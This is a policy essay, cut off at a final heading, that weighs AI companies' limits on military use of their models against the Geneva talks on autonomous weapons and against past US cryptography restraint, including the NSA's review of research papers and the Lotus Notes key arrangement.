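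Unlike Anthropic's limits, the pledge had signatories in two rival countries, but it restrained neither country's military. US Marines tested a Unitree robot armed with a rocket launcher in November 2023, according to the investigative firm Kharon. In 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree robots in an exercise with Cambodian forces. The robots carried assault rifles, according to *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026). Unitree replied in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all such modifications.

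Sun thinks that Unitree "isn't really lying". Local and national authorities gave it tax breaks and official honours for growing, and universities, some of which do weapons research, bought its robots. The army could get the robots without the company agreeing to supply them. This seems to describe the system correctly, but it may understate Unitree's responsibility. Kharon found documents from December 2022 in which North University of China gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of a Unitree purchase. Two months earlier, Unitree had promised to review how its customers intended to use its robots.

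DJI's response to the war in Ukraine was closer to arms control. Both armies were using the Chinese company's drones when it announced, on 26 April 2022, that it would temporarily suspend all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations (DJI, 2022). The company described this as a statement about its principles and not about any country (Gordon, 2022). The suspension treated both sides alike, and because DJI had more than 90% of the consumer market, there was almost nobody else to buy from.

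The drones kept arriving despite the supplier's refusal. RFE/RL's *Chinese Drones Flow To Training Centers Linked To Russian War In Ukraine* describes Russian companies that bought them and trained soldiers to fly them, and intermediaries who supplied both the Russian and Ukrainian armies. A DJI spokesman quoted by DroneXL (2023) compared the company to any maker of consumer electronics and said it could not influence how people used all its products "once they leave our control".

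DJI's equal treatment of Russia and Ukraine didn't affect them equally either. RFE/RL reports that in the first half of 2023, Chinese companies shipped at least $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia and a little over $200,000 worth to Ukraine. These figures overstate the effect of DJI's decision, because they cover all Chinese suppliers and partly reflect the Chinese government's restrictions, and because Ukraine got most of its drones through European intermediaries. Still, the gap is some evidence that refusing both sides can favour whichever has better access to the supplier's country.

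DJI had very few competitors, but its attempt to withhold drones from military use failed because buyers could resell them. A hosted AI model is easier to withhold than a drone because the customer has nothing to pass on, while an open-weight model is harder to withhold.

### Whether the forbidden use matters in war

Governments mostly give up weapons they can do without. Lamberth and Scharre compare chemical weapons, which nearly all states have denounced, with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but are so useful that the nuclear powers keep them. A company can therefore easily keep a limit on something no army wants, but such a limit changes nothing. When a limit covers something important, the army will try to break it or replace the supplier.

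Autonomous weapons are important because a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when jamming cuts the link to its operator, and an army can launch more such drones than it has pilots. It is much less clear how much a large language model adds to such a weapon. Recognising a radar vehicle in a camera image is a job for a smaller, specialised program that can run on the drone itself. In the drone-swarm trial that used OpenAI's open-weight models, the models apparently only turned spoken commands into digital instructions.

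So far the models seem to have mattered more in targeting support, as with Maven in the war in Iran, than in autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's terms with Anthropic did not forbid targeting support as long as people made the decisions. The restriction on autonomous warfare therefore looks more like a limit on future use than on present use. The Pentagon's determination to remove the restriction is only weak evidence that the restricted use has military value, since officials may have cared more about who decides how the models are used than about any particular weapon.

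A limit on a future use can still be worthwhile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that it may be easier to ban weapons that armies do not yet rely on, and they list biological weapons and nuclear weapons in space among the cases where states succeeded in regulating early. The weapon's military significance is fairly clear, but that of the language model inside it is uncertain and may grow.

### The arithmetic of substitution

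When any of several companies could supply what a government wants, the government goes without it only if all of them refuse. If each of *n* companies refuses independently with probability *p*, the probability that all refuse is *p*ⁿ.

If companies have strong scruples and each refuses with probability 0.8, the chance that two companies both refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that all refuse falls to about 0.41 with four companies and about 0.26 with six. For six companies to have a 50% chance of all refusing, each would need to refuse with probability 0.89.

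The number of capable suppliers therefore matters a great deal. Lamberth and Scharre observed in 2023 that the rising cost of training was concentrating the most advanced research in a handful of rich companies. This concentration strengthens the case for supplier restraint because a few companies can maintain a shared limit more easily than many can. However, this applies only if the military needs the most advanced models.

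In practice, companies' refusals aren't independent, and one refusal can make another more or less likely. Engineers at different companies know one another, sign the same petitions and threaten to leave for the same reasons. If a single shared cause made either all the companies refuse or none, the probability that all of them would refuse would stay at 0.8 however many there were.

Competition makes it less likely that every supplier will refuse. Each refusal leaves the contract available and makes it more attractive to the remaining companies. If the first company refuses with probability 0.8 but each of the next five refuses with probability only 0.5, the chance that all six refuse is 0.025. A government can lower that chance further by punishing the first company to refuse. If even one capable company has no objection, the chance is zero.

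### What happened in 2026

The Pentagon's suppliers behaved more like competitors than members of a cartel. According to Chatham House, OpenAI "swooped in" with a new contract after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for a "better and more patriotic" service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". By May, eight companies, including Google, had agreements for classified networks. xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil in August.

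Of the four developers that had held Pentagon contracts since July 2025, only Anthropic refused. If each had independently refused with probability 0.8, the chance of at most one refusal would have been under 3%. Either 0.8 is far too high, or one company's refusal made the others more willing to sign, or both.

A supplier's refusal can affect the terms a substitute offers even when it can't prevent the substitution. If Anthropic had not publicly refused, Google and OpenAI might have found it easier to sign with fewer conditions. Anthropic's influence is hard to separate from that of employees and the press, however, and the published exclusions on weapons are weak, so the effect on weapons looks small.

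### Open-weight models and the value of delay

A company that openly releases a model's weights in effect cannot refuse an army that wants to use the model. Once an open-weight model is good enough for a given military task, an army can use it for that task even if every company with a hosted model refuses. Those companies can at most delay the army's access to the capability.

The length of the delay depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Lamberth and Scharre reported in 2023 that open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E had taken 14 and 15 months to appear. Those are old cases, and the wait may be shorter now. An army that distrusts models from a rival country may have to wait longer for one it is willing to use.

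Suppose, for illustration, that a military gets a model at once if any company agrees to supply it, and waits six months for an open-weight equivalent if all refuse. With two companies that each independently refuse with probability 0.8, the expected delay is 0.64 × 6, or nearly four months. With six such companies, it is about a month and a half.

Delay still has some value. A military limited to open-weight models would stay behind while the refusals lasted, because the best closed models would keep improving. That gap could matter in cyber operations, where defenders may already have fixed the flaws an older model can find, but it would hardly matter for a drone that only needs to understand spoken commands. Switching suppliers also takes time, since the replacement has to work with existing software and pass security checks. Those months give officials time to test a system and legislators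 time to write a rule before armies depend on the weapon.

Replacing hardware can take much longer. In 2022 Ukraine's military drones relied almost entirely on Chinese components. *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* (Fulco) reports that Ukraine has since cut this dependence drastically but still needs some essential Chinese parts. *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Ukrainian company Vyriy presented an alternative to DJI's Mavic with about twice the range. Four years is a long delay in a war, but Ukraine now has a supplier over which DJI has no influence. A military that loses access to an AI model may similarly build or sponsor one that comes with no usage policy.

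Even 15 months is short compared with the more than a decade that governments have already spent on talks in Geneva. Such a delay could help a regulator who has a draft rule ready, but it is unlikely to help diplomats who still disagree about definitions. The premise that the military cannot readily get an equivalent is therefore false for most uses and only temporarily true for the rest.

### Whether restraint only helps rivals

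Critics of company limits often argue that China benefits most if American developers refuse military work. Some historical evidence supports them. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the rules, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

There is also little sign that Chinese suppliers would follow an American example. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts in its data on Chinese military AI were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. A state-owned arms maker is unlikely to forbid its army to use autonomous weapons unless the government wants it to. Private companies have a little more freedom, but Unitree's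 robots appeared in military exercises despite the company's pledge.

Beijing also could not check whether the Americans were holding back. A weapon with advanced software may look the same as one without it, and Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could update the software after inspectors had left. Chinese planners can read Anthropic's usage policy, but also reports that the Pentagon has signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors.

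Anthropic accepted a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Sofi quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". One possible reason Anthropic didn't apply the same argument to autonomous weapons is that a company expects to lose one contract by refusing one use, but loses its place at the frontier if it stops training.

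Critics can't consistently argue both that a refusal is futile because other suppliers step in and that it leaves the country dangerously exposed to China. The faster the Pentagon can replace Anthropic, the less China gains from Anthropic's refusal. The danger is serious only if nearly all capable suppliers refuse, or if replacing one takes months and the military can't wait. In 2026 the Pentagon changed suppliers slowly enough that US forces reportedly still used Anthropic's models in the first strikes on Iran, so the dispute did not leave them without a model when the war began.

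Restraint can also benefit the side that practises it. Schelling and Halperin, quoted by Larsen, thought that the aims of arms control and of national military strategy should be "substantially the same". Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, saw measures against surprise attack as compatible with a national military policy, and thought that cooperating with an enemy might even improve one's own military position. A military is better off without an autonomous weapon that fires on friendly troops or starts an exchange nobody ordered, whatever the enemy does. But this supports a company's limit only if the company is a better judge of the weapon's reliability than the Pentagon is.

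A company's limit could also serve as a first move that invites other countries to follow, but only if the US government adopted it. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced major withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced withdrawals of his own. Larsen counts these initiatives among the best-known examples of informal arms control. Bush, however, commanded the weapons he was offering to withdraw. Anthropic can promise only that Claude will not run an autonomous weapon, not that the United States will go without one, so it has nothing to trade with China.

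Donald Brennan, an early arms control theorist, held that controls should reduce the hazards of armament by more than the risk they add. One company's refusal probably does very little of either, because the military can replace the company. There is no evidence so far that a refusal restrains the rival side, but it does not simply weaken the company's own side, as the critics fear.

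## What the Geneva talks have left unregulated

If a supplier's refusal causes any delay, the diplomats who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could use that time to negotiate rules. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Most of its rules are in five protocols, which deal with fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the others. Campaigners and many governments want a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

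The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets any party block a decision. In the 1990s, the states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines could not get one under the Convention, so they negotiated the 1997 mine convention elsewhere, without the largest military powers.

### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 at informal meetings of experts. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), these meetings were replaced in 2017 by a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the Geneva group). In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The principles added no prohibition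 to the existing law of war.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the task. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it, and delegates worked on it for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025, which scheduled the group's last two sessions, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

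The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has two tiers. The first prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second allows all others if people exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also use it only against "military objects", and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission and that someone can deactivate it in time. The draft also calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, and operator training.

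In den Bosch circulated a shorter draft on 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of the session left. He had removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. That paragraph came closer than anything else in the draft to regulating what a supplier does. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records his reasons for removing it. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

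The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and France listed several subjects that still needed work, including limits on weapons that alter their own mission parameters. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations.

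### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the 2026 report

The agreed definition covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and lethally engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that this is broader than earlier drafts, which required the components to be "functionally integrated". Under those drafts, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Components that operate together may be much more loosely connected, as in a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers where the part that finds the target may change from one attack to the next.

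In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant the same as the old. Sari doubts this, and suggests that assets that are not weapons might now need a legal review because they could supply data to an autonomous weapon. If he is right, it would matter little whether a language model ran on a drone or in a data centre. OpenAI's argument that its cloud-only models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon would then be weaker under the new definition than under the company's own contract.

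Before the group adopted the definition, the chair read out how delegates should understand it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. When personnel pick out a particular enemy formation, he said, humans have determined a specific group of targets. When they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The radar-hunting drone from the earlier example falls under the second case, because its crew chooses a type of vehicle and an area.

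### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Geneva group could only make recommendations. It asked the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, to endorse the text and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

The conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The draft final document left open whether the result would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. States will decide that after they finish drafting. The group is due to meet in March and in August–September 2027.

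Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once. The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate" may matter less than the campaigners fear, since delegates can elaborate a treaty's text as well as negotiate it. The undecided legal form is a bigger problem, because it divided states in November and they will face it again in 2028 under the same consensus rule.

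### Why a majority could not get a treaty

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had already called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Assembly resolutions need only a majority and are not binding.

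The United States and Russia were the main opponents, though their positions differed slightly. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. He argued that existing law was enough, that each state should decide how to control its own weapons, and that autonomous weapons might even reduce harm in war. The American delegate praised the group's work on the definition and on human judgement, and asked for a mandate of several years, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. In November the United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

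China welcomed the report and supported the "continuous development of rules", but did not mention a binding treaty in its short statement. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey joined the consensus on the explicit understanding that the text created no new obligations and should never become the basis for a treaty.

European governments also disagreed with one another. Austria argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that states should draft a protocol. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but could accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for any mandate that everyone could accept. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee responsible for the subject,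 promised to be impartial and said the committee's work contributed to the progressive development of the law.

The ICRC, which has no vote, considered the July version of the report a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit from earlier drafts that would let armies use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The limit would exclude objects that are military targets only while they are used for military purposes, such as a civilian bus carrying troops,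 which may be carrying commuters by the time a weapon strikes.

### Gaps in time, scope and participation

"Gap" can mean several things here, and a company's limit might fill one kind without touching another.

Even if the talks succeed, no binding rule will be in force for years. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026, but they will not decide on the legal form of an instrument until 2028 at the earliest. A protocol would then take effect only after enough states had accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998. At the same pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would enter into force in the autumn of 2031, whereas OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days.

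Because of the gap in scope, some uses would stay unregulated even if every state accepted the text. Domestic surveillance is one, because the talks deal with weapons in armed conflict. Most targeting support is another. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the example of software that draws an operator's attention to objects in a camera's view but cannot respond to them itself. Maven is a much more powerful version of the same arrangement, as long as a person approves each target. The broad definition could cover parts of such a network if it could also attack without approval, but it would not cover an officer hurriedly approving one target after another.

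The ICRC also warns that an army's anti-personnel autonomous weapons might end up with the police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A protocol written for war would not clearly cover police use.

The gap in participation is that some states will not be bound. Under the Convention, drafters have to weaken the text until the most reluctant state stops objecting, and each state can still decline the finished protocol. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter, as the mine convention was, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. Russia called talks in another forum counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving them. Panama, less patient, suggested that the group meet for at most five days if it merely repeated its last mandate.

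### The draft text and the company clauses

The table compares the December 2025 draft, the last full version before the 2026 changes, with the two best-known sets of Pentagon terms. The OpenAI entries are based on the clauses the company has published, because the government has withheld much of the contract.

| | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Anthropic's Pentagon terms | OpenAI's Pentagon contract |
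|---|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | All states that accept it, whoever supplies the weapon | One customer, when it uses Claude | One customer, when it uses OpenAI's models |
| Legal force | None | Contractual | Contractual |
| A drone that chooses which radar vehicle to attack | Allowed, with limits on target type, time, area and number of attacks | Forbidden | Apparently allowed |
| Autonomous attacks on people | No explicit ban, but states should use the weapons only against "military objects" | Forbidden | Apparently allowed if they comply with law and policy |
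| A target list that a person approves | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance at home | Not covered | Forbidden | Deliberate tracking of Americans forbidden, with possible loopholes |

OpenAI's position and the Geneva draft both mostly forbid what the law already forbids, and both allow a weapon to pick its own targets within limits that people have set. The Geneva draft lists the same limits as OpenAI's July principles, plus one on the number of attacks. It also confines the weapon to military objects and requires a way to deactivate it. The draft applies to the whole weapon, whereas OpenAI can restrict only its model's role.

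Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare is much stricter than the draft. In one respect it is even stricter than the ICRC's proposal, which would still let autonomous weapons attack some objects, including military radars. This doesn't make Anthropic more committed to humanitarian protection than the ICRC, which wants a permanent rule covering all software. Anthropic objects partly because today's models are unreliable, and its terms leave the Pentagon free to build the same weapon with someone else's software.

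Company policies and the Geneva text also define the problem differently. A company restricts a use, so its policy allows a drone with an autonomous mode as long as a soldier approves each shot. Under the chair's interpretation of the Geneva definition, the same drone counts as an autonomous weapon because it could attack without the soldier. States would then have to test and review it as one, even if they intended to keep a person in charge. The Geneva approach has an advantage here for systems like Palantir's, where a single approval is the only step left for a human.

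OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where some other rule "requires human control". The Geneva talks could strengthen it by producing a binding protocol that the United States joined. Whether the protocol provided such a rule would depend on its exact wording. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". By September the American and Turkish delegates were both referring to "control and human judgment". With the words in that order, a government lawyer could argue that the judgement has to be human but the control does not. France understood the same text to confirm that humans keep control.

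### Which gap the clauses fill

The clauses do most to fill the gap in time. While Anthropic's terms applied, the Pentagon had a contractual duty not to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and no treaty imposed a comparable duty. But this duty covered only one company's models and ended when the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, so Anthropic filled a small part of the gap for a short time.

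The companies' limits cover less of what the Geneva talks leave out than one might expect. Anthropic and, more weakly, OpenAI restricted domestic surveillance, which the talks will never cover. This contributes to civil liberties but not to arms control. On targeting support, the larger military omission, the companies' Pentagon terms leave out nearly the same thing as the Geneva text.

A contract has one advantage over a treaty in participation, because the United States can refuse to sign a protocol and still be bound by the terms of a supplier whose product it wants. Anthropic's clause briefly bound the US government in this way while that government was resisting "human control" in Geneva. But no such contract is known to restrict the Russian or Chinese armed forces, and the US government removed the limit as soon as it became inconvenient.

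Governments could use contracts to require the Geneva measures from their suppliers before any treaty exists. At the March session, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Canada's defence department held a side event on this subject. According to the description on UNODA's meeting page, procurement is the phase in which officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A ministry could, for instance, refuse to buy a drone that its crew cannot deactivate. The customer rather than the supplier would be setting the limit, but it would cover every company that wanted the contract.

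### Do private limits help the talks or get in their way?

One argument for company limits is that they preserve a norm against autonomous weapons until states are ready to act. If every supplier accepted these weapons without comment, diplomats might find in 2028 that the practice had become too normal to restrict. A concern about the limits is that they make a treaty seem less urgent. A minister who believes that companies have already ruled out autonomous weapons has less reason to put political effort into the Geneva talks.

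There is some evidence that the dispute over Anthropic's terms drew attention to the talks. Varella writes that it put autonomous weapons at the centre of public attention a few weeks before the March session, and she uses the dispute to argue for a binding treaty. During that session, the number of states prepared to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70. Varella does not attribute the increase to the dispute, and it came partly from a group of African states that joined together. The initial group also existed before the dispute, since Brazil had spoken for 42 countries in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

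The contracts of Anthropic's competitors are also weak evidence of a norm. OpenAI and Google agreed to nearly everything the Pentagon wanted, but both included language about autonomous weapons, apparently because they thought saying nothing would look bad. A norm that exists only in contract language may not restrain anyone, but critics can quote that language.

There is even less evidence that company limits reduce the pressure on states. If they did, support for a treaty should have fallen in 2026, but it grew. The United States, Russia and Turkey based their objections on existing law, national discretion and procedure, not on anything the companies had promised. The effect could be stronger in national parliaments than in Geneva. Klyman warns that the public may believe in a ban that a private contract has already waived. This might reduce the pressure on parliaments, but nobody seems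 to have measured it.

Both claims probably overrate the companies' influence on the talks. Russia argued in a 2024 working paper, well before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that the group had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The states that joined the call for negotiations in March 2026 could not outvote Russia, and a more popular norm would not have changed that.

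## Supplier restraint in cryptography

From the late 1970s until 2000, American researchers and software companies held back some of their work on encryption, mostly because their government wanted them to. Encryption makes a message unreadable without the right key. It is dual-use, since a bank and a foreign navy can run the same program, so its history suggests roughly how long suppliers can keep such a technology scarce. But that history probably makes supplier restraint look more effective than it would be for AI, because the US government threatened people who spread encryption too freely, whereas in 2026 it rewarded companies that accepted the terms Anthropic had refused.

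### Why encryption counted as a munition

In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) recounts how US Army codebreakers gave the Pacific Fleet an advantage that led to victory at Midway. In 1972 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, deciphered the Soviet negotiating position in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty talks.

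*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA worried open research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes the agency could not break, or to discover that their existing codes were weak. Publications might also expose American codes, and some of the equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War. But Wallerstein noted that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

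Encryption could even hinder arms control. In 1978 the Soviet Union began to encrypt the signals some of its missiles sent during re-entry, which American analysts needed to verify the limits then under negotiation. No American export rule could have prevented this, because the Soviet Union had its own cryptographers.

The State Department put encryption devices and "technical data" about them on the Munitions List, alongside arms and ammunition. Exporting a listed item required a licence, and according to Pierce, wilful violations carried a fine of up to $100,000, two years in prison, or both. Technical data included unclassified information that someone could use to design or make a listed item, and an American who disclosed such information on a visit abroad counted as exporting it.

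By the 1990s, U.S. export controls on encryption depended on the length of the key, measured in bits. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* puts the threshold for munitions control at 40 bits. In late 1996 the Clinton administration transferred non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer submitted a plan for "recovery" products, which let someone other than the user obtain the key. These rules did not limit what companies could sell inside the United States.

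### The voluntary review of research papers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Hellman later recalled that the NSA was "apoplectic" (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014, Stanford Magazine). In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineers' association IEEE that a conference at Cornell might break the arms-export rules. He wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The conference went ahead in October, and Hellman presented his students' papers himself, partly because Stanford could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills than a student's.

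At the agency's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests and press coverage.

Drawing on a declassified NSA history, Corrigan-Gibbs reports that an internal panel gave the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary methods. Inman sought a law first, but the draft made no progress. The Justice Department had concluded in a 1978 memorandum that using the arms rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional. The agency turned to voluntary restraint because compulsion had become legally and politically difficult.

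The American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at Inman's urging. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, could not assess how much secrecy was necessary.

The group's 1981 report proposed that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after an appeal.

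Davida cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that Davida also considered electronic espionage against private companies a greater danger than anything in the papers. Outside the group, a committee of advisers to the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research, also objected, calling the scheme a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's purpose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

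Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted to the NSA by 1982, and Landau counted 35. Both say that the agency raised concerns about only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how these were resolved. By January 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency told Landau only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had not published a piece of work because of an NSA request. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93% of submissions.

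The scheme seems to have drawn substantial participation, although Pierce judged it a failure in 1984 and quoted a description of it as "all but officially ignored". Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 35 submissions were a large share. But the figures don't count papers that researchers decided not to write, and a low rate of objections may mean either that the agency was reasonable or that few papers threatened it.

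The arrangement also benefited the agency because, as Landau points out, it is easier to follow the competition if the competition sends you its work. The agency sometimes helped researchers in return. In January 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on a method three Israeli scientists had devised for proving one's identity without revealing a password. The scientists had already presented it at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States and at two conferences in California. The government lifted the order within two days of hearing complaints, and one of the inventors, Adi Shamir, publicly thanked the NSA for its help.

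The scheme's weakness was that one uncooperative person could undo everyone else's restraint. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on fast encryption in software by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Merkle had given the paper to colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reports conflicting accounts of Xerox's reasons for holding it back. Company officials said the NSA had asked them not to publish, but a Xerox vice-president said the company had made a business decision unrelated to pressure from the agency. The NSA had no record of reviewing the paper. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue him.

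Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review process lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. He also thought the damage was smaller than he had feared, because for a long time hardly anyone outside governments wanted strong encryption. If he was right, weak demand may have protected the NSA's eavesdropping more than the researchers' restraint did.

### The Lotus Notes compromise

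Companies restrained themselves by selling weaker products. IBM did this in the 1970s when it designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and businesses used for decades. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

The number of bits in a key matters because an attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table is based on a hypothetical machine that tests a billion keys a second.

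| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |

By 1996 the 40-bit limit was embarrassing American exporters. Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, sold Notes, a program for email and shared documents. American customers already had a version with 64-bit keys, but foreign customers had "basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography", according to Ray Ozzie, whose company developed Notes for Lotus (*Crippled Notes export encryption*, 1996). Lotus negotiated a solution with the government called "differential workfactor cryptography", also the title of its technical backgrounder (1996).

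The export version, Notes Release 4, encrypted each message with a 64-bit key. It then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to the message as a "workfactor reduction field". Only the holder of the matching private key could read the field. According to *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), the NSA therefore had to find only the remaining 40 bits to break a message, while anyone else had to find all 64.

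After reading 24 bits of the key, the NSA had to search at most 2⁴⁰ keys. Any other attacker had to search up to 2⁶⁴, about 16.8 million times as many. On the machine in the table, the NSA would need at most 18 minutes for a message that could take a foreign competitor 585 years.

The compromise protected customers from criminals and commercial rivals better than a plain 40-bit product would have, as long as the NSA kept its private key secret. It gave them no more protection from the NSA itself. Ozzie did not defend it on principle. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes him as saying, "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution." Lotus limited its product to get permission to export it, and would have exported full 64-bit encryption if the government had allowed it.

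### How the restraint ended

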